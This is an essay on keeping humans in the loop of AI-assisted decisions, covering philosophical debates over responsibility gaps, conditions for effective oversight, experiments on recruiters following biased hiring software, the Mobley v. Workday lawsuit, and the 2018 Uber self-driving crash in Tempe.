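# Keeping humans in the loop: using AI to augment human judgement, and where this fails

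## The accountability gap and the case for augmenting people

Organisations use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a job interview or a loan, what a scan shows, and which building a missile should hit. Many laws, companies and professional bodies require a person to make the decision, or at least approve it, an arrangement commonly called a human in the loop. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) defines this as a system that cannot finish its task until a person steps in, for example by approving the move from one stage to the next. With a human *on* the loop, the system runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A recruiter who reads a ranked list of applicants and picks whom to invite is in the loop, while someone behind the wheel of a car that steers itself is on it.

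The person in either position is the overseer. The provider designs and supplies the system, and the deployer uses it and employs the overseer (some authors call the deployer the operator). If a university buys software to mark exams, the software company is the provider, the university is the deployer, and the lecturer who checks the marks is the overseer. Augmentation means using AI to inform a decision that a person still makes, while automation means letting the system decide.

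One reason to prefer augmentation is that a person might catch the machine's mistakes or notice that a case is unusual. Another is that somebody has to answer for the outcome, which holds even if people are no better at the task than the machine. In 1979 somebody at IBM wrote on a presentation slide that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Trystan Goetze explains the appeal of this argument with the example of a loan application. If a financial advisor turns an applicant down, the applicant can ask for the reasons, call them biased, and complain to the advisor's supervisor or to a regulator. An applicant rejected by a program may get no reasons and may not know where to complain.

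### The gap

An accountability gap arises when an AI system is involved in a harm and no person can fairly answer for it, because nobody had enough control over the system or knew enough about it. Philosophers often call this a "responsibility gap", after Andreas Matthias's paper *The responsibility gap* (2004), which started the debate.

Matthias begins from ordinary practice, in which people hold someone responsible for an outcome if that person knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among suitable alternatives. A machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, and once the operator knows this, control passes from the manufacturer to the operator. An operator who burns down a house with a normal candle is therefore solely to blame, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

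Learning systems upset this, because nobody can write the manual for them. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was, and steers by what it has learned. It falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and correctly written, and that the fatal choice rested on data the vehicle gathered after landing. Similarly, a lift that learns the traffic in an office tower might leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but that proof wouldn't have predicted this wait. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so Matthias sees them as a feature of the design, not a sign of sloppy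 work. Society can then blame people for things they couldn't control, accept that nobody is accountable, or do without the machines, though Matthias didn't think the last option was realistic.

Part of Matthias's argument is dated, because he worried mostly about machines that keep learning in use, and many current systems stop learning before they are released. But the behaviour of a model that doesn't change can still be hard to foresee. Wood and Rebera point out that with large neural networks, neither users nor developers have a reliable way to see how an input led to an output. Developers may also retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the old one.

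Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias found one of four gaps, the culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame for a harm. Their example is an avoidable road crash that no single party could have predicted or prevented alone. It involves a driver, a car maker, two software companies, data from other drivers, and the agencies that set standards and license people to drive. In a moral accountability gap, people lose the ability to explain their conduct to each other, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. A public accountability gap opens between citizens and the state when discretion moves from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors, whose work the public rarely sees.

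The last of the four, the active responsibility gap, comes before any harm. It occurs when the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent damage, or do but lack the training or will to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their side effects is somebody else's job.

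They also note that bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before machine learning, whenever so many people contributed to a result that no one person had really done it. The doctor in their example is already a human in the loop, and there is still a gap even though she makes the diagnosis herself with help from a machine.

### The case that there is no gap

Some philosophers think all this is a mistake. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects both the pessimists who want to halt the technology and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, since on his view there is nothing to bridge. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), sums up the argument as a choice between two cases. Perhaps one can trace responsibility to some human, who can then answer for what the machine did. Or perhaps one can't, and the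 machine is no fit target for blame either. Then the demand that somebody answer was misplaced from the start, much as it would be after a lightning strike. (Danaher himself accepts that there are gaps, and argues that society should welcome some of them.)

Tigard adds that people assign responsibility in messy situations all the time. *Diffused responsibility*, a paper on AI in clinical decisions, gives the example of a pet owner, who is responsible for the damage the pet does even without direct control of it, and even if nobody could have foreseen the harm. The owner may have very little causal responsibility, meaning that their own contribution made little difference to the outcome. But they still have role responsibility, which is the set of duties that come with a position, regardless of how much the person in it can influence.

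*Find the Gap* (2024) supports Tigard up to a point. It argues that if missing knowledge or control were enough to cancel responsibility, people could hardly hold each other responsible for anything, because such lapses are so common in human life. But it objects that Tigard doesn't say what justifies the practices he relies on. Other sceptics accept that there are gaps but deny that they matter. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss one such view, from Simpson and Müller, who argue that bridges sometimes collapse with nobody to blame, and that society accepts this so long as the builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has settled what reasonable precaution means for AI, and that this was the original question.

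The denial seems right about the lightning strike but less helpful about the loan. Somebody chose to install the lending software, so there are people to trace, but which of them should answer, and for what, is still open. The pet comparison is also weak, because an owner decided to keep a dog and enjoys its company, while an overseer may simply have had the system added to an existing job. Even if role responsibility without control is fair for the owner, it may not be fair for the overseer. Goetze instead proposes that the developers and the institutions that use a system should take responsibility for it as parents do for a child, by explaining, apologising and putting things right, even where nobody can blame them for the harm.

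### Augmentation

The idea that computers should help people think, and leave the judging to them, is older than the worry about accountability gaps. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis", which described a partnership in which people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and evaluate the results, and machines do the routine work in between. He had tracked his own working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up and plotting graphs. The language of augmentation comes from "Augmenting Human Intellect", a 1962 report by Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute. Both men made their case on the grounds that people with computers would get more done, rather than on accountability. Licklider thought the partnership was an interim stage, after which machines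 would do the thinking alone, and said it might last ten years or five hundred.

The word has since taken on a moral meaning. The American Medical Association prefers "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", to stress that the tools should assist clinicians and not replace them. *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from June 2026, describes a banking manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible for a lending model's mistakes. She questions the model, flags suspect outputs and takes responsibility for the corrections. As evidence that such people are useful, the article cites research on radiologists who used an AI tool on over 32,000 scans. They overrode the tool about one time in fifty, and close to 90% of those decisions were correct.

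That is a good record, and it counts against the idea that overseers serve no purpose. But it covers only the cases in which the radiologists disagreed with the tool. The harder question for accountability is how often they agreed with the tool when it was wrong.

The accountability argument for augmentation goes like this:

1. A person makes the final decision.
2. That person understands the decision and could have decided otherwise.
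3. So that person can answer for it.

On Matthias's account of responsibility, the conclusion follows from the two premises together but not from the first alone, as a counterexample in his own paper shows. Before discussing learning machines, he describes an ordinary Mars vehicle that a technician steers by hand from Earth. A sandstorm blocks the view, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle drops into a hole. Although a human gave every command, Matthias thinks nobody would hold the technician responsible, and he's surely right.

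The first premise is much easier to secure than the second, because a deployer can satisfy it with a signature box. Checking the second requires looking at what the overseer sees on the screen, how long they get for each case, and what happens to them if they say no. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm", and so creates an illusion of control.

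An experiment shows that one premise can hold without the other. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and the overseer had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI greyed out the actions it judged unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last round every action led to a crash, so that every participant would have one to answer for. Those left with a single action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause it. Yet they held the same position as everyone else. They could also veto the remaining action, and did so in 22 of 700 decisions, but rejecting it did nothing to save the drone.

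Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, so it doesn't take much real choice to restore the feeling. Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could therefore add a worthless second option just to keep holding the overseer responsible. The study is limited because it measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were, and because the participants were amateurs with nothing at stake. The group with no choice was also the only one that made better decisions than the others, which is a problem for anyone who wants both safety and accountability.

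### What the second premise requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that effective oversight takes four things, which are enough when the overseer has all of them: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The lecturer with the exam software can illustrate all four conditions, and her situation is close to a real one. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people from computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check 82 student test answers that an OpenAI model had marked, which is under 15 seconds an answer.

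Causal power means the overseer can make a relevant difference. The lecturer has it if she can change a mark before it counts. If the exam office has already sent out the results and files her corrections unread, she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that isn't connected to anything. An option can be real even if it is unattractive, as when she could hold back a whole year's results but would become unpopular for doing so.

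Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what might go wrong and what would help. The lecturer needs to know the subject and see the student's answer as well as the mark. She doesn't need to understand everything about the software, but it helps to know what kind of answer it tends to misjudge. She also needs time, and 15 seconds won't be enough for an essay. Many of the workshop participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

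Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it out. By the seventieth answer, late in the evening, the lecturer may look over the page without taking anything in. Sterz and colleagues include cases where the work is so dull that a normal person's mind can't help wandering, which is a problem with the job rather than the overseer's character.

The simplest of the four is fitting intentions, which means she has to want the marks to be right. If she mainly wants to go home, or her department mainly wants a high pass rate, she may approve the marks without checking them properly, even if she has everything else she needs.

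According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so they are a fuller version of the second premise. The fourth makes a responsible overseer effective as well. This distinguishes two kinds of failure that look the same from outside. Suppose the software gives a student the wrong mark and the lecturer approves it. If she could have caught the error but didn't bother to check, she was a bad overseer and deserves the blame. If the software never showed her the student's answer, the oversight was just as bad, but blaming her would be unfair.

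All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the word "sufficient" vague because a factory robot and an admissions office call for different things. The definition alone therefore can't determine whether a given overseer meets the conditions. It also doesn't require one person to bear all the responsibility. A deployer that had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent a harm shares responsibility for it with the overseer. Gaube and colleagues go further and recommend layers of oversight, in which one person corrects single outputs as they appear, another watches for patterns over weeks and can have the system retrained, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. The phrase "that person" in the three-line argument tends to obscure the possibility of sharing oversight in this way.

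### Two doubts

One doubt about the second premise is that the overseer may not know enough. Matthias considered having a human expert verify each output and take responsibility for it, but dismissed the idea in a footnote. The cancer-detecting system he was discussing was meant for places without a pathologist, and he wrote that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have its own expert. That argument hasn't held up, since hospitals and banks now buy AI for their experts to use. He also argued that supervision fails when the machine has information that the person lacks or works too fast for anyone to follow, and this reason has held up better. Sterz and colleagues point out the irony that organisations often bring in AI to improve on human experts and then appoint the same experts to oversee it.

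Still, the overseer doesn't always need to understand the machine. Wood and Rebera describe a security system that flags an unarmed man as a threat, for reasons nobody can reconstruct. A guard looks at the video, sees that there is no weapon, and dismisses the alert. The guard can do this without understanding the system because the video is a separate source of evidence about the case. The lecturer has one too, in the student's answer. A judge who reads a computer's estimate that a defendant will reoffend is worse off, because the judge can't check it against events that haven't happened yet.

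And people who have such evidence may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or rely on the absence of a warning, despite other evidence. An overseer with this bias approves a wrong mark because the software gave it, or overlooks a fault because no alarm went off. Sterz and colleagues explain that this bias is most likely with systems that usually work well, because it is then quite rational to pay attention to something else. After a long period without trouble, it can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The World Economic Forum article cites a review in which wrong advice from a machine increased incorrect human decisions by about a quarter, and adds that experts are as prone to this as beginners.

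The other doubt is whose judgement it is. An overseer may be well informed and free to decide, yet still work within limits the designers set. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, illustrate this with delivery routes. A planner who draws up a route by hand will try to keep it short but won't find the very shortest, which leaves the drivers some slack. Software can find a route very close to the shortest, which removes that slack. Designers usually minimise distance or time because those are the standard goals in their field, and they seldom include where the driver would like to stop for lunch. The planner then chooses among routes that all ignore this preference, and in theory is accountable for the result.

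*Owning Decisions* (2024) calls this kind of problem the "attributability gap". A person who knew the facts and had control meets the usual tests for blame, but the decision may still not be fully their own. Explanations from the system don't obviously help. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) report a worry among researchers that explanations give designers even more say over what users see.

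This doubt can be taken too far, since textbooks, teachers and employers shape everyone's judgement, and doctors still answer for their diagnoses. It is stronger where the overseer can't tell that a choice was made, and so can't correct for it. The planner, for example, could have restored the lunch break if someone had mentioned that it was gone. Bellenguez and colleagues want the designer and the decision-maker to share responsibility, but admit that some problems then go unaddressed because each side assumes the other is dealing with them.

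## Hiring software: dividing responsibility between the maker and the employer

A recruiter who picks interviewees from a ranked list is in the loop, but somebody else wrote the software that ranks the applicants. In *Augmented Intelligence, Augmented Responsibility?*, Lüthi, Matt and colleagues (2023) analyse a program that collects the applications for a job, scores every applicant, and passes on the top 10%. The employer's staff always decide whether to accept or reject its suggestions. The employer bought the program as standard software, a ready-made, mass-market product that each customer adjusts through its settings.

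Suppose the shortlists keep favouring men. The provider can say that it sold a tool and had no control over how the employer used it, and the employer can say that its staff had no control over how the program calculated the scores. Both replies are partly true, so it can be unclear who is responsible even though a person made every decision. Blaming the recruiter doesn't settle the matter either, because she sees only the 10% of applicants on the shortlist. She can reject any of them, but she can't recover a good applicant from the other 90%. For most applicants, she therefore lacks both the knowledge and the power that effective oversight requires.

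### Distal and proximal reasons

Lüthi and colleagues want a rule for dividing blame between the provider and the deployer. They start from the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of when a group can be blameworthy. The group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to act on that judgement. Any firm with competent staff meets the first two conditions, so the two firms are left to argue about control.

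Each firm does control how far the system responds to moral reasons. The provider supplies what Lüthi and colleagues call distal reasons, which are general values that it builds in at the design stage without considering any particular customer's values. A provider that cares about neutrality might prevent the program from continuing until the employer enters unbiased data, and the employer's staff would have to comply even if their own firm had other priorities.

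Proximal reasons come from the people using the system and concern the case in front of them. For example, a recruiter who suspects that the scores are skewed may want to set them aside and rank the applicants by hand. She can do so only if the provider makes it possible to see all the applicants and the employer allows it. She should be able to override the system unless her reason conflicts with a value that the provider built into it.

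The last step links control to blame. When neither kind of reason governs what the system does, nobody properly controls it, and the more often this happens, the larger the gap. Each firm is responsible for the part of the gap it could have closed. The provider is responsible for building in bad values or none, and for shutting out the judgement of the deployer's staff. The deployer is responsible for buying a poor product, or for stopping its staff from using their judgement when the product allowed it.

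Lüthi and colleagues apply this to four versions of the hiring case. In the best one, the provider has added a warning that appears when the top 10% are too alike, for example because most share a gender or educational background. The warning comes with a diagram of how the program weighed the criteria. The provider also lets the employer ignore the warning, extend the list to the top 20%, or hide the scores and show the staff every applicant in alphabetical order. The employer chooses to hide the scores. Both firms have done what they could, so neither deserves much blame.

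Suppose another employer uses the same software but switches the warnings off, because it wants a standard process in which staff always see a score. It likes the results so much that it makes the score compulsory in promotion decisions, a use the provider never intended. In this case the employer is responsible, because a provider can't prepare its product for every possible use. The provider would share the blame if it had knowingly sold the software to a customer with such plans.

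The blame moves to the provider if it leaves out the warning and the choices for fear that rivals could learn how its scoring works. Staff then get a score but cannot find out what it is based on. In this case, the employer knows this and uses the program only as a support, and only for jobs with many applicants. Lüthi and colleagues put almost all the responsibility on the provider, and say the employer is at most to blame for using the system at all. This seems generous to the employer, because staff are least able to check whom the program rejected when a job has many applicants.

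In the worst case, the same secretive provider sells to an employer that knows the software's limits but still thinks it is quite good, and orders its staff to rely on the software's selection. The two firms are then about equally responsible.

### Does the theory close the gap?

Under the theory, neither firm can excuse itself by blaming the other. Lüthi and colleagues think a contract between them doesn't change this, because a firm can contract away its liability but not its moral responsibility. This is useful because in many real disputes both firms could have done more.

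The theory from Lüthi and colleagues mostly assigns the responsibility gap rather than closing it. By a large gap they mean that there is a lot of blame to hand out, whereas Matthias means by a gap that there is nobody to blame. His kind of gap remains even when both the maker and the employer have been careful. Suppose the program marks down people who took time off to care for a parent, which no warning about gender or education would pick up. Those applicants have been harmed, but the two firms have hardly anything to answer for. One could accept this as bad luck, as some philosophers do when a well-built bridge collapses, but the theory gives the applicants nobody to complain to.

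Lüthi and colleagues also cover only firms' responsibility and leave that of individuals for later research. They therefore don't settle what the recruiter is responsible for if her employer ordered her to rely on the list.

The careful employer does well because it hides the scores whenever a warning appears, but the program then only sorts applicants by surname. An employer that bought it to avoid reading a thousand applications probably won't choose that setting.

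The theory also assumes that giving staff more room for their own reasons makes the gap smaller. This is true only if they use that room and their reasons are good. Lüthi and colleagues reasonably say that no experiment can directly confirm or refute an ethical theory like theirs, but researchers can test this assumption, and two groups have come close to doing so.

### When people follow a biased system

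Many employers already keep a person in the hiring process. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Their own experiment, run from the University of Washington, tested what this review achieves when the software prefers one race.

The researchers recruited 528 members of the public in the United States online. In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group the participant was in. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth had the wrong background for the job, and the researchers threw out any round in which a participant picked that candidate, because it suggested inattention. All the candidates were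 men, and their names and memberships of student or cultural associations indicated their race. Half of the 16 jobs were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

Each participant did one round without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations: one neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. For the moderate version, Wilson and colleagues measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates when screening résumés, and used the same rates. The severe version recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Some participants saw biases that matched common stereotypes about race and status, and others saw the reverse.

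Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant preference for either group, but they followed biased advice. For well-paid jobs, the moderately biased system favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. When the severely biased system favoured white candidates, participants also favoured them in 90% of rounds. When it favoured the other group, they favoured white candidates in only 9%. Participants therefore resisted the severe bias a little, but hardly resisted the more realistic, moderate bias at all.

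The 90% figure is less drastic than it sounds, because in the rounds that counted the three places always split two to one between the races, so "favouring" a group means giving it two places instead of one. The candidates were also equally good, so it wasn't stupid to let a recommendation break the tie. The participants weren't professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices. Real recruiters might do better, although participants with hiring experience didn't make noticeably different decisions from the rest.

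The result is worrying for oversight because a biased shortlist looks normal to the overseer. Each participant saw a severely biased system once. A single screen that recommends two white men for a management job could easily be a coincidence, and only someone who sees the results of many rounds can tell that it isn't. At a real company, that would be the deployer or the provider. This supports the view of Lüthi and colleagues that most of the responsibility belongs with the firms.

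Distrusting the software wasn't much protection. Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed decisions by only 4% on average when it matched the usual stereotypes, but by 49% when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people are better at resisting a bias when it is obvious, so training should also cover unfamiliar ones.

As a remedy, the researchers also had some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair racial groups with ideas such as high status. Some employers use the test in bias training. Taking it made people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, but the evidence is thin because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, thinks people should stay critical, but she says in the University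 of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "I don't want to place all the responsibility on people using AI." She wants the scientists who build the systems to make them less biased, and she also wants government policy.

### When people ignore it

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a larger experiment with professionals and real money (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first recruited more than 500 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. As a stand-in for a job, the applicants added up as many rows of numbers as they could in five minutes. They also said how much they would pay back if lent 100 points that they could turn into 300, which stood in for a loan.

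The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI for each task. The discriminatory kind took gender and nationality as inputs, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair kind left both out, which lowered accuracy (from about 91% to 85% for hiring).

Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and score on a short interview questionnaire. About a third worked without AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the discriminatory AI. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The professionals earned more if they chose a good worker or an honest borrower, and the applicants earned extra only if somebody chose them. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned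 those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not measurably change how much professionals relied on the AI. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, they picked that person only 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

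The professionals' own preferences help to explain this. Before the choices began, Gaudeul and colleagues asked them how much each characteristic mattered. Only 17% said that gender was irrelevant, and only 10% said nationality was. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer people from their own country. When choosing without AI, the professionals as a whole leaned towards women and Germans, and were less likely to pick someone from the other country. However, bankers working alone did not discriminate by gender or nationality.

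Adding the AI changed these biases in ways that are hard to predict. The discriminatory AI made Italians less likely to be successful, even though people mostly ignored its advice. Both the fair and the discriminatory AI reduced the preference for women. The fair AI left gender out of its grades, while the discriminatory AI gave men better grades, which happened to offset the existing bias but isn't a reliable way to remove it.

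A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Overseers could overrule it, and some did so to choose the kind of person they already preferred.

Gaudeul and colleagues had feared something worse, that a fair AI would help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and an employer will hire the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better. An accurate AI reports 7 and 6, so the employer hires the man. Without the AI, the employer has to guess, and might guess 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment didn't find this effect, since the professionals' preferences had about as much influence with AI as without.

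Ignoring the AI didn't lead to better choices either. Professionals without AI hired workers who got about 59 sums right, no better than random picks. Professionals with AI did about the same. If they had always followed its recommendations, their hires would have averaged about 65 with the discriminatory AI and 61 with the fair one. Those last two figures probably overstate the AI's ability, because the researchers trained it on the same applicants it later graded.

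The Americans copied the software's choices and the Europeans mostly didn't. Unlike the Americans, the Europeans had a reason to prefer one candidate over another, money at stake and a warning, and they had just written down their own preferences. Any of these differences could explain the gap in behaviour, and neither experiment can show which does. A busy recruiter with 200 similar applications may be closer to the Americans, while a manager with firm views about who she wants is closer to the Europeans.

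Having a person decide after the software has run doesn't make the outcome fair. A provider's bias can pass through a human decision, and an overseer who disregards the software may add another bias. This is a problem for Lüthi and colleagues, who treat an employer as nearly blameless once it shows its staff every applicant and lets them decide. Their rule that built-in values come before staff's reasons ought to rule out a recruiter's prejudice, but nothing in the program enforces neutrality once the scores are hidden and the list is alphabetical.

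Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that somebody has to check the decisions after people have made them, as well as test the software beforehand. They also want companies to review the cases where staff overrule the AI. That job falls mainly to the employer, which has the records. The employer may need outside pressure to do it, because the 13 professionals interviewed afterwards generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. These professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the system.

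### Mobley v. Workday

A California court is now considering the provider's responsibility. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to manage staff and recruitment. *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (WSB-TV, 2026) reports his claim that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*).

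Anti-discrimination law mainly targets employers, and Workday was not the employer in these cases and did not reject anyone in its own name. But in July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of the work of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join together, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, a federal judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

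Workday's latest defence resembles the one Lüthi and colleagues imagine a provider making. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises court papers of 10 November 2026 in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. It argues that a court could therefore only judge job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent.

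This argument has some merit. If customers do control the settings, some may have misused a reasonable product while others used it carefully. But the argument also assumes that the recruiter's decision separates the software from the rejection, and the participants in Wilson's experiment made their own decisions too. That experiment used simulated recommendations, so it can't show that Workday's product is biased or that recruiters follow it.

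Workday also argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This similarity may well weaken their case, but it also shows how little a rejected applicant can find out, since a rejection letter looks the same whether or not a program ranked the application.

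Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The position is less settled for providers. On 9 March 2027, Judge Lin will hear two motions about whether applicants can sue Workday together. The plaintiffs are asking to sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants, which Workday opposes. Workday is asking her to break up the existing group with age claims, which would leave its members to sue one at a time. Even if Workday loses on both motions, that would not settle whether it is liable for its customers' hiring decisions.

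## Supervised self-driving cars: blame without control

Someone who supervises a self-driving car is on the loop, ready to take over if the car makes a mistake. Rafaela Vasquez was supervising a test car for Uber in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had developed the driving system and also employed Vasquez, so it was both provider and deployer, and the dispute over blame was mostly between Uber and its own employee.

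### The crash in Tempe

The fullest account of the collision is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had the car's own data and video from a camera facing the driver. The car, a Volvo with Uber's computers and sensors added, was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting.

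| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console. |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The system switches several times between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object. |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle. |
| 1.5 | It goes back to "other". She is now partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around her. |
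| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle again, directly in the car's path. It is too late to steer around her, and the system holds back the brakes for one second. |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up. |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gently. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel. |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The company knew that people cross roads this way, because it trained its drivers to watch for them. Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it also dropped the record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one.

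Uber had also limited what the car could do in an emergency. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when this second began. After that, the car would brake firmly only if this could prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though firmer braking would have softened the impact.

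The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The car's emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

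That left Vasquez to brake in an emergency, and she wasn't watching the road. Her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone. The agency calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

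Newsday (2023) reports a different account from her lawyers, who claimed that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee. Soon after the crash, Vasquez told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records show no input from her at that point.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave drivers a tablet for the notes and dropped the second person so that it could run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the drivers and could have known that they were looking at their phones, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules. The investigators found no sign that anybody had checked Vasquez, who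 had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had recently received a reward for her performance.

### Who answered for it

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures to keep them alert, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The agency doesn't assign legal blame, so this ranking had no direct legal force.

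Prosecutors did have to assign blame. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to another county. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. The case against Vasquez went back to the local office. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, she was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

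At that hearing, Newsday reports, her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". Uber had settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, which Fortune (2018) saw as a way to avoid a court precedent on liability.

Uber did suffer some consequences. Arizona suspended the company's right to test there, and Uber closed its Tempe operation. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh, it put two people in each car again, left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and installed cameras that alert a driver who looks away for several seconds. Only Uber could have made these changes before the crash, so it is hard to accept that Vasquez alone should have faced criminal charges.

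### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that human overseers can end up protecting machines in a similar way. When a complex system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, while the technology keeps its reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it, because of how designers divide the work and how the press tells the story.

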